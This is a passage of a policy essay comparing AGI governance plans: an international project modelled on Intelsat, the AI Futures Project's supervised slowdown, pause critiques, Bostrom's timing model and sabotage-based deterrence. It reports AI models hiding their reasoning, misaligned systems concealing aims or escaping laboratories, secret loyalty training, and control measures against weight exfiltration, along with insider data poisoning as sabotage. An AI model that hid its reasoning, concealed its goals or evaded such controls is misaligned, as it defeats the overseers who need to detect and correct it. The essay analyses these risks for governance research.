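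A major decision would need two thirds of the nine founders, or six, so the United States would need five allies, and any four of the other founders could block it. The voting threshold is less clear. If the 52% is a share of all votes, the United States would need almost 15 more percentage points, nearly everything the other founders hold. But companies cannot vote. If they bought the whole 23% and the threshold counted only shares with votes, the United States would have at least 52 of 77, or 67.5%, and would pass two thirds alone. The founder rule would then be the only constraint, and MacAskill's draft treaty text omits it, so anyone negotiating for the smaller countries would want to restore it.

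The ordinary decisions may be more important than they sound. Starting a training run is not listed as a major decision, although the run would have to follow a safety policy approved by two thirds of votes. It is also unclear whether "deploying" includes using a model inside the project to do AI research. If it doesn't, the United States could start an intelligence explosion by simple majority, provided the safety policy allowed it.

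MacAskill adds physical safeguards in case the United States seizes the project. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for all the data centres. The United States might well refuse this, so MacAskill also mentions a milder version in which each founder could destroy only the chips it owned.

The founders would also divide the encrypted weights among themselves. One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing, which hides a key as one point on a curve and gives each founder a different point. If the curve is a fifth-degree polynomial, any six points determine it and reveal the key, while five leave every possible key equally likely. This protects a model in storage, but a data centre normally has to decrypt the model to run it, and a government with soldiers in the building might then copy it.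 Chips can shield data while they process it, but Brundage notes that their protected areas were too small for a full-sized model.

### What the original Intelsat did

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains where the voting rules come from. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked aides how the United States could win the space race. One answer was a global satellite network, which would impress developing countries and prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a private network that mainly served rich ones. Congress created a company, COMSAT, to work with other countries, and in 1964 the United States signed interim agreements with Canada, Japan, Australia and European governments.

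Those agreements gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members, so the Americans had to win over some Europeans. After 60 days without agreement, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5%, which Canada, Japan and Australia could supply together. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

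The Americans had secured a fast deal by promising to renegotiate it. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped their share at 40%, required COMSAT to give up management of the system, and made it easier for members to set up separate regional networks. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, then lost ground to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables. In 1984 President Reagan decided that more competition would serve the national interest, according to *Telecommunications* (2005), a statement to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office. Rival companies complained that Intelsat's official status gave it unfair advantages, and Congress called for full privatisation in 2000. Intelsat became a private company in July 2001, and SES, a satellite company in Luxembourg, has since bought it (SES 2025).

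Intelsat's history shows that governments can set up a joint project in a strategic technology quickly, in this case within two years of the American law, and that a dominant country may prefer sharing control to acting alone. But the United States had little to fear from a foreign competitor. The Soviet Union did not launch its rival network until 1971, and that network stayed small. A second satellite network also threatened nobody's survival, so Intelsat never had to use force to stop anyone from building one.

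MacAskill and Hadshar point out other differences from Intelsat. AGI would have far greater military importance than satellites, and private companies own most of the chips. The United States also depends on allies to make chips, as it didn't for satellites, which gives those allies more bargaining power but might slow negotiations. In a discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, they added that Intelsat shared all its technical information with members, while an AGI project could share only some.

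The promise to renegotiate is where I̶n̶t̶e̶l̶s̶a̶t̶ the comparison is weakest.

The Americans accepted a smaller share in 1973 partly because they still needed other countries' cooperation. MacAskill's treaty likewise requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, but by then whoever controlled a superintelligence might not need anyone's cooperation.

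### Concentrated power

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Tom Davidson, concludes that merging Western projects is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing companies have the expertise to notice when one of them misbehaves, and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best systems to keep up, which spreads the benefits. A single project would have no rivals to expose it or push it to sell its best systems, and it would work more closely with the American government. A small group could then more easily keep the best AI for themselves, or secretly train it to be loyal to them, and use it to seize power permanently.

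A well-designed project could reduce the danger. For example, it could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and its charter could forbid political lobbying. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that this would be enough, because competitors constrain a company without needing its consent, while a powerful project could ignore its own charter.

MacAskill replies in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) that power may become concentrated anyway. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the first project to build it could automate the economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up, which would in effect make it a world government. A company's board is not designed to govern the world, and a single country might become a dictatorship. In a coalition, the other governments could resist if one became authoritarian. MacAskill prefers that the members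 be democracies for the same reason. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

Both arguments seem right, and which matters more depends on how fast AI improves as it approaches superintelligence. Merging companies that would otherwise stay roughly level removes a real protection, but if one would pull far ahead, control by nine governments with kill switches is better than control by one chief executive. Even then, the coalition helps only if the safeguards work against its strongest member, which would host half the data centres. Most people in the world would have no vote, which MacAskill calls unjust, though he thinks the United States would not accept less influence.

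### Slow bureaucracy

Brundage says that a CERN for AI could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. Governments might fill it with political appointees or water down every decision until nobody objected. A member with its own secret project might use its vote to cause delay. Brundage would limit the project to jobs that existing companies can't do better, and plan in advance how to wind it down if it failed.

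Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes MacAskill's solution, which gives other countries influence over only a few decisions and lets the United States make the rest. This would probably work, but it would weaken the protection against American domination. Intelsat offers mixed evidence. It built its network fast, but GAO reports that by the end its own decision-makers thought privatisation would let them act more quickly.

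Some slowness is welcome in a project meant to be cautious, but it becomes dangerous if outsiders are catching up or if the project has to respond quickly to signs that its AI is escaping control.

### China outside the project

MacAskill's plan invites China to join but assumes the United States would not accept it as a founder. Even if China bought the whole 23% available to later members, it could not block a major decision. MIRI's draft would give China the same veto as the United States. Under MacAskill's plan, China would have to give up its own frontier development in exchange for profits, access and a promise from its main rival. That looks like a bad deal unless China expects to lose the race.

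Hadshar and Davidson expect that if China refused, it might merge its own companies, try harder to steal the project's model or blockade Taiwan. The world would then have two large, hostile teams, and in the racing model the risk in that situation is 50% or more for µ = 1 and full enmity. Brundage hopes that an open project with good security could bring China in later. Until then, the project could draw on more researchers and keep some of its discoveries to itself, so it might stay ahead even if China had as many chips. The project would be more likely to win, but it would still have a rival. Brundage accepts that the plan might fail, as the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy did in the 1940s.

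### Building faster to get ahead

MacAskill accepts that training runs 3 to 10 times larger would speed up development, but he would "gladly trade" time before AGI for more control over the final stages. The argument is that safety research will go much faster once AI systems can do it, so a month's delay after that point would reduce the danger of superintelligence more than a month's delay now.

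But the lead might not be very long. If training methods keep becoming three times more efficient each year, a rival with a third of the compute could match the project's model about a year later, and a rival with a tenth in about two years. Either lead would still be far longer than the few months that MacAskill thinks could be hugely valuable, but theft or a Chinese merger would shorten it. Hadshar and Davidson add that leaders who had presented the project to voters as a way to beat China might find it politically harder to stop, even with a longer lead. The project would certainly speed up development first, and the pause that this was meant to make possible would then depend on a later government's restraint.

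### MacAskill's own doubts

MacAskill only tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, and expects many details of the proposed design to be wrong. The main worries are that the arrangement would be very unusual, that a committee of governments might make bad decisions, and that power would be more concentrated than under well-regulated private development. MacAskill published the design mainly so that a good version would exist if a crisis suddenly made leaders want an international project.

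MacAskill has also become more hesitant since first writing it. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that companies would solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly. METR later found that AI is already speeding up development at Anthropic, which gives some reason to reconsider the first view, although it doesn't show how far the acceleration will go. The second view looks harder to sustain given the doubts about safety inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

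## The case for a supervised slowdown with many developers

A supervised slowdown, the compromise between a pause and a restriction, would let many companies continue under a shared limit on capability. The most detailed version is Plan A, which *AI 2040* (2026), from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, sets out as a year-by-year story with more than a dozen supplements. Daniel Kokotajlo's team there earlier wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

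Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast. It assumes that the American government makes good decisions, while other countries behave as they plausibly would, which includes cheating when that benefits them. The authors expect superintelligence around 2030 if nobody intervenes, and in the story the agreement delays it to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, report that the authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Even if it happened, Kokotajlo would still put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

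### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the new president offers China a deal. China accepts because it shares many American fears about AI and, as it is losing the race, would be better off with an enforced tie. Both governments declare where their AI chips are, move them into licensed data centres and admit each other's auditors. Plan A projects that this will account for 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The plan therefore begins with a short pause, during which companies may run existing models but not train new ones while the two countries negotiate the detailed rules.

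Training resumes in the early 2030s. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek build more capable models in the monitored data centres and offer them worldwide. The United States and China raise the limit on capability at the same time and rate. Other countries follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but they have little say in decisions.

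The governments also limit how fast each country can add chips and robots, so that neither outgrows the other. These limits are very loose. *Plan A by AI 2040* reports that production is allowed to grow fourfold each year, and that the American cap for 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents. The assumed world total at the start of 2029 is about 200 million, so the United States alone could have 25 times that many in 2032.

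Under the slowdown, progress would come mainly from extra chips rather than better algorithms, because inspectors can count chips and governments can destroy them, whereas nobody can take back an algorithm once it has spread. More legal chips would also make hidden ones less useful. The scenario includes a possible secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is 1/400 of the world's supply in 2029 but only 1/10,000 of the American cap in 2032, unless the project can get more. The extra chips would make a collapse of the agreement more dangerous, so each country would build its new data centres where its rival could force their destruction.

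In 2035 the governments stop raising the limit. By then the best systems outperform top human experts and are much cheaper and faster, but they are still similar enough to present models that existing alignment methods might mostly work. Daily life still changes quickly during the slowdown. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, and everyone receives a "citizen's dividend" from an economy that AI has made enormously richer.

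AI systems then spend about five years on alignment research. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve the problem alone in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could do so in a few years. In the story, the AIs succeed by 2040. Governments give aligned AIs the final say over a few matters, such as launching nuclear weapons, and leave ordinary policy to people. The AIs then start an intelligence explosion. If alignment were still unsolved in 2040, the pause at expert level could continue until it was solved. Plan A thus contains the kind of conditional pause MIRI wants, but at a far higher level of capability.

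### Open research, closed models

Under the plan's rule of "total research transparency", every frontier company would have to publish its algorithms, explain how it trains its models and show outsiders what its research clusters are doing. Customers' conversations would not become public. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the rule the "beating heart" of the plan, because countries would use the disclosed information to decide what to prohibit. A government that disliked some line of research could ask the others to ban it.

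Outside researchers could check a company's safety claims instead of trusting them. A chief executive who wanted models with a secret loyalty would have to train them in public view. Companies and countries that had fallen behind could copy the leaders. A company would also spend less searching for better algorithms if its competitors got them immediately, which would slow the kind of progress the authors find hardest to control.

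The financial argument is weaker than it looks. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan, one reader replied that a company could still profit from being the first to use a discovery. Another suggested that the freedom to publish might attract researchers and help them work faster. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, reportedly accepted on a podcast that slowing algorithmic progress would depend more on regulation than on transparency.

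Plan A would not let companies publish the weights of frontier models. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes two reasons. First, a secret project could use a downloaded model as its research workforce, and *AI 2040* forecasts that in an unrestrained race, only two months would separate AI that outperforms top experts from superintelligence. Second, people can easily strip the safeguards from an open model and ask it to help design a biological weapon. Under Plan A, everyone could read the recipe for a frontier model, but only the monitored data centres would have enough chips to follow it.

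### Why the authors reject an open-ended pause

The authors call a complete shutdown Plan S. They take it seriously, but think that even a well-run version would plausibly collapse within about a decade, as arms-control treaties often have, and lead to another dangerous race. If development has to restart, they want it to restart early and under good conditions.

A longer agreement also gives cheaters more time. If a hidden project needs more than ten years to build superintelligence, governments can tolerate the risk during a ten-year agreement but not during a fifty-year one. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would make the ban harder to enforce, until a university could train a dangerous model on its own hardware. Astral Codex Ten adds an argument against a long pause that the main scenario leaves out. The longer the world waits, the more likely it is to suffer a nuclear war or an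 engineered pandemic that AI could have prevented, and this risk could eventually exceed the remaining risk from AI.

The authors also explain when they would choose differently. Plan S is better to the extent that the agreement is stable, and that building more capable AIs early on would contribute little to safety or add more danger than it removed. Plan A is better if the agreement is unstable and more capable AIs would be both helpful and safe. This test covers two of the four possible cases:

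| | More capable AIs would help, safely | They would add more danger than help |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement would last | Either plan could work | Plan S |
| The agreement would collapse | Plan A | Neither plan works well |

MIRI's view belongs in the top right and the AI Futures Project's in the bottom left. In the bottom right, Plan A would build dangerous systems, while Plan S would only postpone them. Krueger's proposal to dismantle the chip supply chain fits the bottom right best, because rivals would need years to rebuild the factories if the agreement collapsed. A reader asked why governments willing to adopt Plan A would not dismantle the supply chain instead. The reply was that this might be as good or better, although any hidden chips would then matter more.

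The best versions of Plan S, in the authors' view, would stop development for several years and then resume with a safer plan. Plan A also starts with a stop, so the disagreement is over whether to build expert-level systems before anyone has solved alignment. In Zvi Mowshowitz's collection *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be to abandon modern methods, and doubts that people would listen. He still sees some value in trying, because the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

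### Many developers or one

Kokotajlo calls a monopoly or oligopoly on AI "terrible" because a few chief executives or one president would command an army of AI geniuses that nobody else could match. Under Plan A, companies in several countries would reach the same limit and wait there. Customers could choose between similar models and find out how each company had trained its own. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other countries, rather than a global regulator, would check that it was doing so.

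In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams usually makes everyone less careful. Teams in the model skip precautions because doing so may let them win. If every team has to stop at the same limit and publish its discoveries, a careless team may reach the limit sooner but cannot go further or keep its discoveries to itself, so it has less reason to skip precautions. A shared limit can therefore provide some of the safety benefit of a monopoly, but only if governments enforce it.

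More developers still means more places where something can go wrong. If ten companies each had an independent 1% chance of letting a dangerous system escape, the chance of at least one escape would be almost 10%. To reduce this risk, Plan A would have AI systems from other companies and countries watch each developer's models, which might catch mistakes that a lone project would miss. Nobody knows whether that would make up for the larger number of developers, so having many developers seems to protect better against tyranny than against accidents.

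Even the protection against tyranny has gaps. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments would have physical access to almost everything people do with AI. Data centres would promise to keep no record of users' conversations, but that promise would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million would be covered by a weaker, probabilistic promise, and up to 100 billion by none. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work with much more private computing, and even without the ban on open weights. He also thinks surveillance would be worse under every alternative except perhaps Plan S.

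A reader then argued that any governments able to carry out Plan A could drop the parts that protect the public. The response was that power shared among several governments, some of them democracies, is far better than a single global dictator. That is true, but MacAskill could make the same argument for a project with nine founding countries.

### Holding AI at expert level

One reader found it hard to believe that, in a world with millions of human-level AIs and entirely public research, people could still choose after ten years whether to hand over power. Under the authors' own forecast, governments would have to wait about five years at a point where an unrestrained developer could reach superintelligence in two months, which adds to this doubt.

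The plan relies on *control*, which means preventing an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. Data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. Other AI systems would watch for suspicious behaviour and alert human monitors. Companies would keep their models' written reasoning readable, and researchers would deliberately build misaligned models to see whether they could escape. Publicly available models would be bad at AI research.

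The authors think these precautions could work up to about the level of top human experts, though not for superintelligence. If they were wrong, they would stop development at whatever lower level people could still control. The sceptical reader thought AI had already passed that level, and placed it before companies built models that reason at length before answering. This view is extreme, but employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have since described internal models that hide their reasoning, which would weaken one of the main safeguards.

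It may also be hard to tell when to stop. Kokotajlo says a capable misaligned system might conceal its aims until it no longer needed to. If so, several years without an obvious incident would be weak evidence that people were still in control.

### Disputes with no settled procedure

Countries would make joint decisions through a body called the Consortium, but the scenario gives it no definite voting rules. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. The discovery could be worth a fortune, but safety tests are much less informative if a model can pick up new abilities later. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, while American regulators want to ban it. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

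*Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that international agreements normally exist to narrow this kind of bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. If talks failed under Plan A, the only option left would be to destroy data centres. The post asks whether the authors want "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but that muddling through with open research would still be safer than a secret race. In the interview with Rodriguez, he compares the arrangement to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly even though the Soviet Union was spying on the Manhattan Project.

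A less dramatic failure seems more likely. Another reader imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method that makes its models slightly smarter. American officials take months to act because they are also handling complaints about biased European models and a data centre that harms fish. By then several Western companies have copied the method, and no leader wants a diplomatic crisis over a small improvement. The reader doubted that rules on algorithms could slow progress by more than a factor of two.

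The default may therefore matter more than the outcome of a vote. Under MIRI's draft, developers can use only approved methods, so a disputed method stays prohibited until the United States and China agree. Under Plan A, a company can apparently continue until somebody persuades its government to intervene. Governments could adopt MIRI's rule for new training methods and keep the rest of Plan A, but either country could then block progress indefinitely.

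The limits on chips and robots would also be difficult to agree on. *Plan A by AI 2040* expects them to be the hardest part of the deal, because a per-person limit would reduce China's lead, and the United States would object to limits based on what each country already had. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the whole plan has the same problem, because helping Chinese companies catch up would appeal to Beijing but alienate Washington.

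### Public research and a cheaper route to superintelligence

If researchers keep publishing, one of them might discover an algorithm efficient enough for people to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Everyone would learn about it at once, and controls on large data centres would no longer help. A reader who feared this wanted governments to restrict advanced AI research to people with security clearances and to station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories.

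Kokotajlo worried that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and companies' safety claims, but was open to stricter rules if governments could limit the harm. Another participant noted that both governments would still learn about the efficient algorithm, and either could run it without the other's knowledge. Secrecy would gain some time by preventing thousands of other people from starting a superintelligence project, but it would not make the agreement stable, because the two governments could still hide one.

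Defenders of Plan A reply that most algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Switching to a transformer was worth as much as having 6 times the compute at about 10¹⁵ operations, and 28 times at about 10¹⁷. Someone with a small cluster would therefore gain much less from a discovery like this than a company with a huge data centre. These results are reassuring about improvements to existing methods, but less so about an entirely new approach that works well at small scale, and a single discovery of that kind could defeat the plan.

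### Limiting chips and letting algorithms advance

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong and worked on the scenario, thinks some alternatives are better. One is a version of Plan S that lasts more than 25 years. Another is "Plan A*", in which governments would keep much of Plan A but tightly restrict the supply of chips instead of building enormous numbers of data centres. Researchers could still improve algorithms, but more slowly, because they would have less compute for experiments. Habryka thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

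In Cotra's simple model of research, a hundredfold cut in experimental compute slows algorithmic progress tenfold, so three years' worth of improvements would take researchers thirty years. But if companies also used AI systems to increase research labour a hundredfold, the two changes would cancel out. A shortage of chips would also limit how many AI systems could do research, but this limit would loosen as better algorithms let each system run on less computing power. Governments might therefore have to restrict the use of chips for AI research as well as the number of chips.

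Plan A* is more practical because officials would not have to judge every new algorithm. The reader who imagined the Indian company trusts governments far more to control physical objects like chips, factories and lithography machines than to judge algorithms. Rivals would also have fewer chips to race with if the agreement collapsed.

However, hidden chips would be more dangerous than under Plan A. A secret project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would keep a larger share of the world's chip supply, and it could use every improvement published by researchers working legally. If the agreement failed after 20 years, the race would resume with fewer chips but much better algorithms.

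## The case against both a pause and a monopoly

People who oppose both strategies have little in common. Some think ordinary AI development is already fairly safe, while others expect a reckless developer to lose control of its AI but doubt that a treaty would prevent this. Their alternatives range from companies with shareholders all over the world to threats of sabotage.

### Alignment research needs something to study

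In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make catastrophe more likely. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they watch what it does and correct its faults, and Belrose thinks alignment works the same way. A pause then would have left researchers testing their ideas on GPT-4, which Belrose thought companies could already align quite well. The field had been in a similar position before 2020, when it had no general-purpose model to study. Researchers wrote theory and ran toy experiments, and Belrose thinks little of that work helped with later models.

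Belrose was also optimistic because developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. Training adjusts all these numbers to favour the behaviour that developers reward. Belrose expected it to weaken any secret plotting by a model against people, since plotting would not improve the model's feedback.

Later events support Belrose's view that newer models are valuable for research. GPT-4 did not reason at length before answering, so researchers could hardly have used it to study how the newest internal models hide their reasoning. But the fact that these models hide their reasoning also counts against Belrose's optimism about training, which should have removed this behaviour. A pause today would also hold back research less than one in 2023 would have, because researchers could keep studying much stronger models than those available then,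 as MIRI's draft agreement would allow.

Trial and error may also stop working when it matters most. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that nobody can repeatedly test the later stages of an intelligence explosion at full scale without risking disaster. Belrose agrees that a sudden jump in capability would be most dangerous, but expected progress to be gradual unless a pause let unused computing power build up. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic makes gradual progress look less certain, even without a pause.

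### Who keeps going during an incomplete ban

Belrose doubts that every important country would join a pause, because each could gain enormous wealth and military power by refusing or cheating. If only Western countries paused, their least cautious researchers would join laboratories elsewhere, perhaps working remotely. Illegal laboratories would rent chips abroad, and legal ones would look for loopholes, such as building models slightly smaller than the limit and using them more efficiently. As foreign developers caught up, politicians would want to lift the pause all at once.

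Nobody has tried such a pause, so these predictions are untested. The closest comparison is probably American export controls on AI chips, which did not stop large-scale smuggling into China. Supporters of a pause have responded by asking for more complete bans. Belrose complained that most proposals ignored hardware, whereas MIRI's draft covers chips, research and countries that refuse to sign. The broader coverage closes many loopholes but makes the agreement harder to negotiate. A single international project would need much the same ban, so it would face the same problem.

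In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher is more hopeful that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. If progress is gradual, leaders will be able to see the danger in existing systems instead of having to imagine it.

### A ban strong enough to work might never end

Matthew Barnett (not Peter Barnett of MIRI) worries that a pause could succeed and last too long. In 2023 he put the chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date, at 10 to 50%. Some moratoriums end quickly, as the biologists' pause on recombinant DNA did in the 1970s. But after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a complete phase-out. The United States never banned new nuclear plants, but regulators kept adding requirements,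 and nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

AI seems especially likely to follow the nuclear pattern, because nobody knows how to prove that a system is not hiding its intentions. If governments demanded proof before lifting the ban, they might wait for decades or even centuries.

They would also have to keep everyone else from breaking the ban. Matthew Barnett compares the problem to tax havens, which survive because each one profits from ignoring what other countries want. The profits from AI would be far larger, and as training became cheaper, more people could cheat. He concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. The effects of that police state might outlast the pause, just as communist rule still influences how eastern Germans vote.

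People more often worry that a pause would be too short than that it would become permanent. The AI Futures Project expects even a well-run shutdown to collapse within about a decade. Both worries can be right, because weak enforcement makes a pause more likely to collapse and strong enforcement could let it become permanent. Remedies for one problem tend to make the other worse. An expiry date, for example, helps prevent a permanent pause but makes collapse easier.

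One reader replied to him that governments would sooner abandon a pause than accept totalitarianism, so a pause would add little to the risk. This is plausible if governments openly face that choice, but surveillance could also grow in small steps. Barnett and Scher acknowledge some of the danger, rating the risk of locking in bad values or a bad regime as medium under their Halt. That is no better than under light regulation, though lower than if the United States raced for dominance.

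### How long it is worth waiting

Any delay could also lead to more deaths, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might be able to cure most of what kills them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore compares building one to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette. The analysis counts only the interests of people already alive.

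Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live. With superintelligent medicine, everyone might face the same yearly risk of death as a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, it still raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97%

This compares launching now with never launching. It may be better to wait, because safety research could reduce the risk. In Bostrom's next model, the risk starts at *p* and falls at a constant rate *r*, while people die at a yearly rate of *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. Waiting is worthwhile until the next bit of safety progress no longer makes up for the people who die in the meantime. The best delay is

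*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Some examples:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay if risk starts at 20% | Best delay if risk starts at 50% | Highest risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1% |

If safety research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate pace, even in more elaborate versions of the argument that allow for impatience, risk aversion and a better quality of life after the launch.

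Bostrom also argues that a pause is most valuable once a system capable of AGI exists. Researchers can then examine the system and use its help, so safety should improve fastest in the first weeks and months. He therefore recommends getting to AGI quickly, then waiting for months or perhaps a few years before deploying it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Ideally the front-runner would pause alone and use up its lead, since such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Failing that, the United States and China might briefly suspend large training runs and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

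An international body with sole control over the timing of superintelligence could keep putting it off for too long. This is a problem for a single project as well as for a pause.

MIRI could accept the formula and disagree about the numbers. If the risk started at 99% and fell by only 1% a year, the best delay would be about 35 years, in line with the decades MIRI wants. But the risk of killing everyone would still be 69% at launch, which shows how much the formula's result depends on ignoring future generations. Bostrom notes that his own 2003 work found that very long delays can be worthwhile if those generations count. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer a limit of three in a million, the risk the physicist Arthur Compton would accept before the first atomic test, which some scientists feared might ignite the atmosphere.

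The late pause also depends on people being able to study the finished system safely. A misaligned superintelligence might escape from the laboratory before anyone decided to deploy it, in which case the pause would have to come earlier.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the paper's support for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself justify any policy. In an online discussion, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a defender of the paper describes its moral standpoint as only one part of a more plausible view. But a critic in the same discussion expects people to quote the surgery comparison as a general argument for speed.

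### Companies with shareholders everywhere

Another option is to leave development to companies but open their ownership to investors worldwide. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes letting private investors, pension funds and foreign governments, including America's rivals, buy shares in the leading developers. If the developers were American, the United States would set safety rules and could stop them from releasing a model or training a stronger one. It would promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell. Having some data centres abroad would make that promise harder to break.

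Much of this already exists, and Anthropic's planned share sale would bring the industry a little closer to it. Courts have long experience of protecting shareholders, but no international organisation has built frontier AI. A new one might take years to negotiate and would struggle to keep secrets if it recruited staff from nearly 200 countries.

Shared ownership might also make rivals less desperate to win. In the racing model by Bostrom, Armstrong and Shulman, this would reduce enmity between teams, which lowers the risk of disaster much more with two teams than with five.

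Owning shares does not guarantee much control. Bostrom gives the example of three classes of share that carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes, the last of which might go to founders. If 1% of a company's shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, that 1% would have 91% of the votes. He argues that ownership would still be less unequal than in an American government project. He estimates that world share ownership has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything. The figure for a project that belonged equally to all Americans and only to them would be 0.96. This is a better argument against nationalisation than against an international project that shares its profits.

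Bostrom does not say whether there should be one such company or several. The one-company version, in which governments would hold back its competitors, is a monopoly. He also concedes that shares would not, at present, persuade rivals such as China to give up their projects, because the United States might still refuse to export the best models. Supporters of a single project can fairly reply that most of the race would then continue. Supporters of a pause doubt that governments would leave companies alone for long. Barnett and Scher expect governments to step in as AI becomes important to their armed forces, and have seen no credible account of how light regulation could last.

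### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it. Each side would also suspect the other of continuing in secret. They reject a monopoly because rivals would see the data centre from space and attack before its owner could use it to gain control of the world. They think the threat of such attacks could hold back superintelligence, and call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

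A rival would start by spying on the project. It might then pay an insider to tamper with the training data, or covertly hack the system so that the finished model performed worse than expected. If this failed, the rival could openly attack the power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. Building it underground could take three to five times as long, giving saboteurs more time to interfere.

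Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to prevent accidents by making clear what would provoke each kind of attack and by building data centres far from cities. Inspections would help states avoid attacking a site that only runs chatbots. Countries might also agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. If all this worked, the result would be close to a pause without a treaty.

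Critics doubt that MAIM would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two mathematically. Suppose a nuclear first strike succeeds with probability π and wins a prize *V*, but otherwise leads to a loss *D*. Leaving aside the cost of the strike itself, attacking pays only if

π*V* > (1 − π)*D*

At π = 0.5 the prize has to be larger than the loss, and at π = 0.1 more than nine times as large. Weapons that can survive a first strike keep π low, so both countries can afford to wait. A country that lost the race to AGI would have no equivalent of those surviving weapons if the winner dominated it in every field. Sabotage therefore has to succeed every time, before the rival finishes, whereas nuclear retaliation comes after the attack.

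Mutual sabotage also requires each rival's project to be open to attack. Barnett and Scher point out that projects would need enough security to keep out terrorists but not enough to keep out foreign governments. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very good at resisting hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain. A government that feared for its sovereignty might use missiles even at the risk of nuclear war, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under mutual sabotage and low under their own plan.

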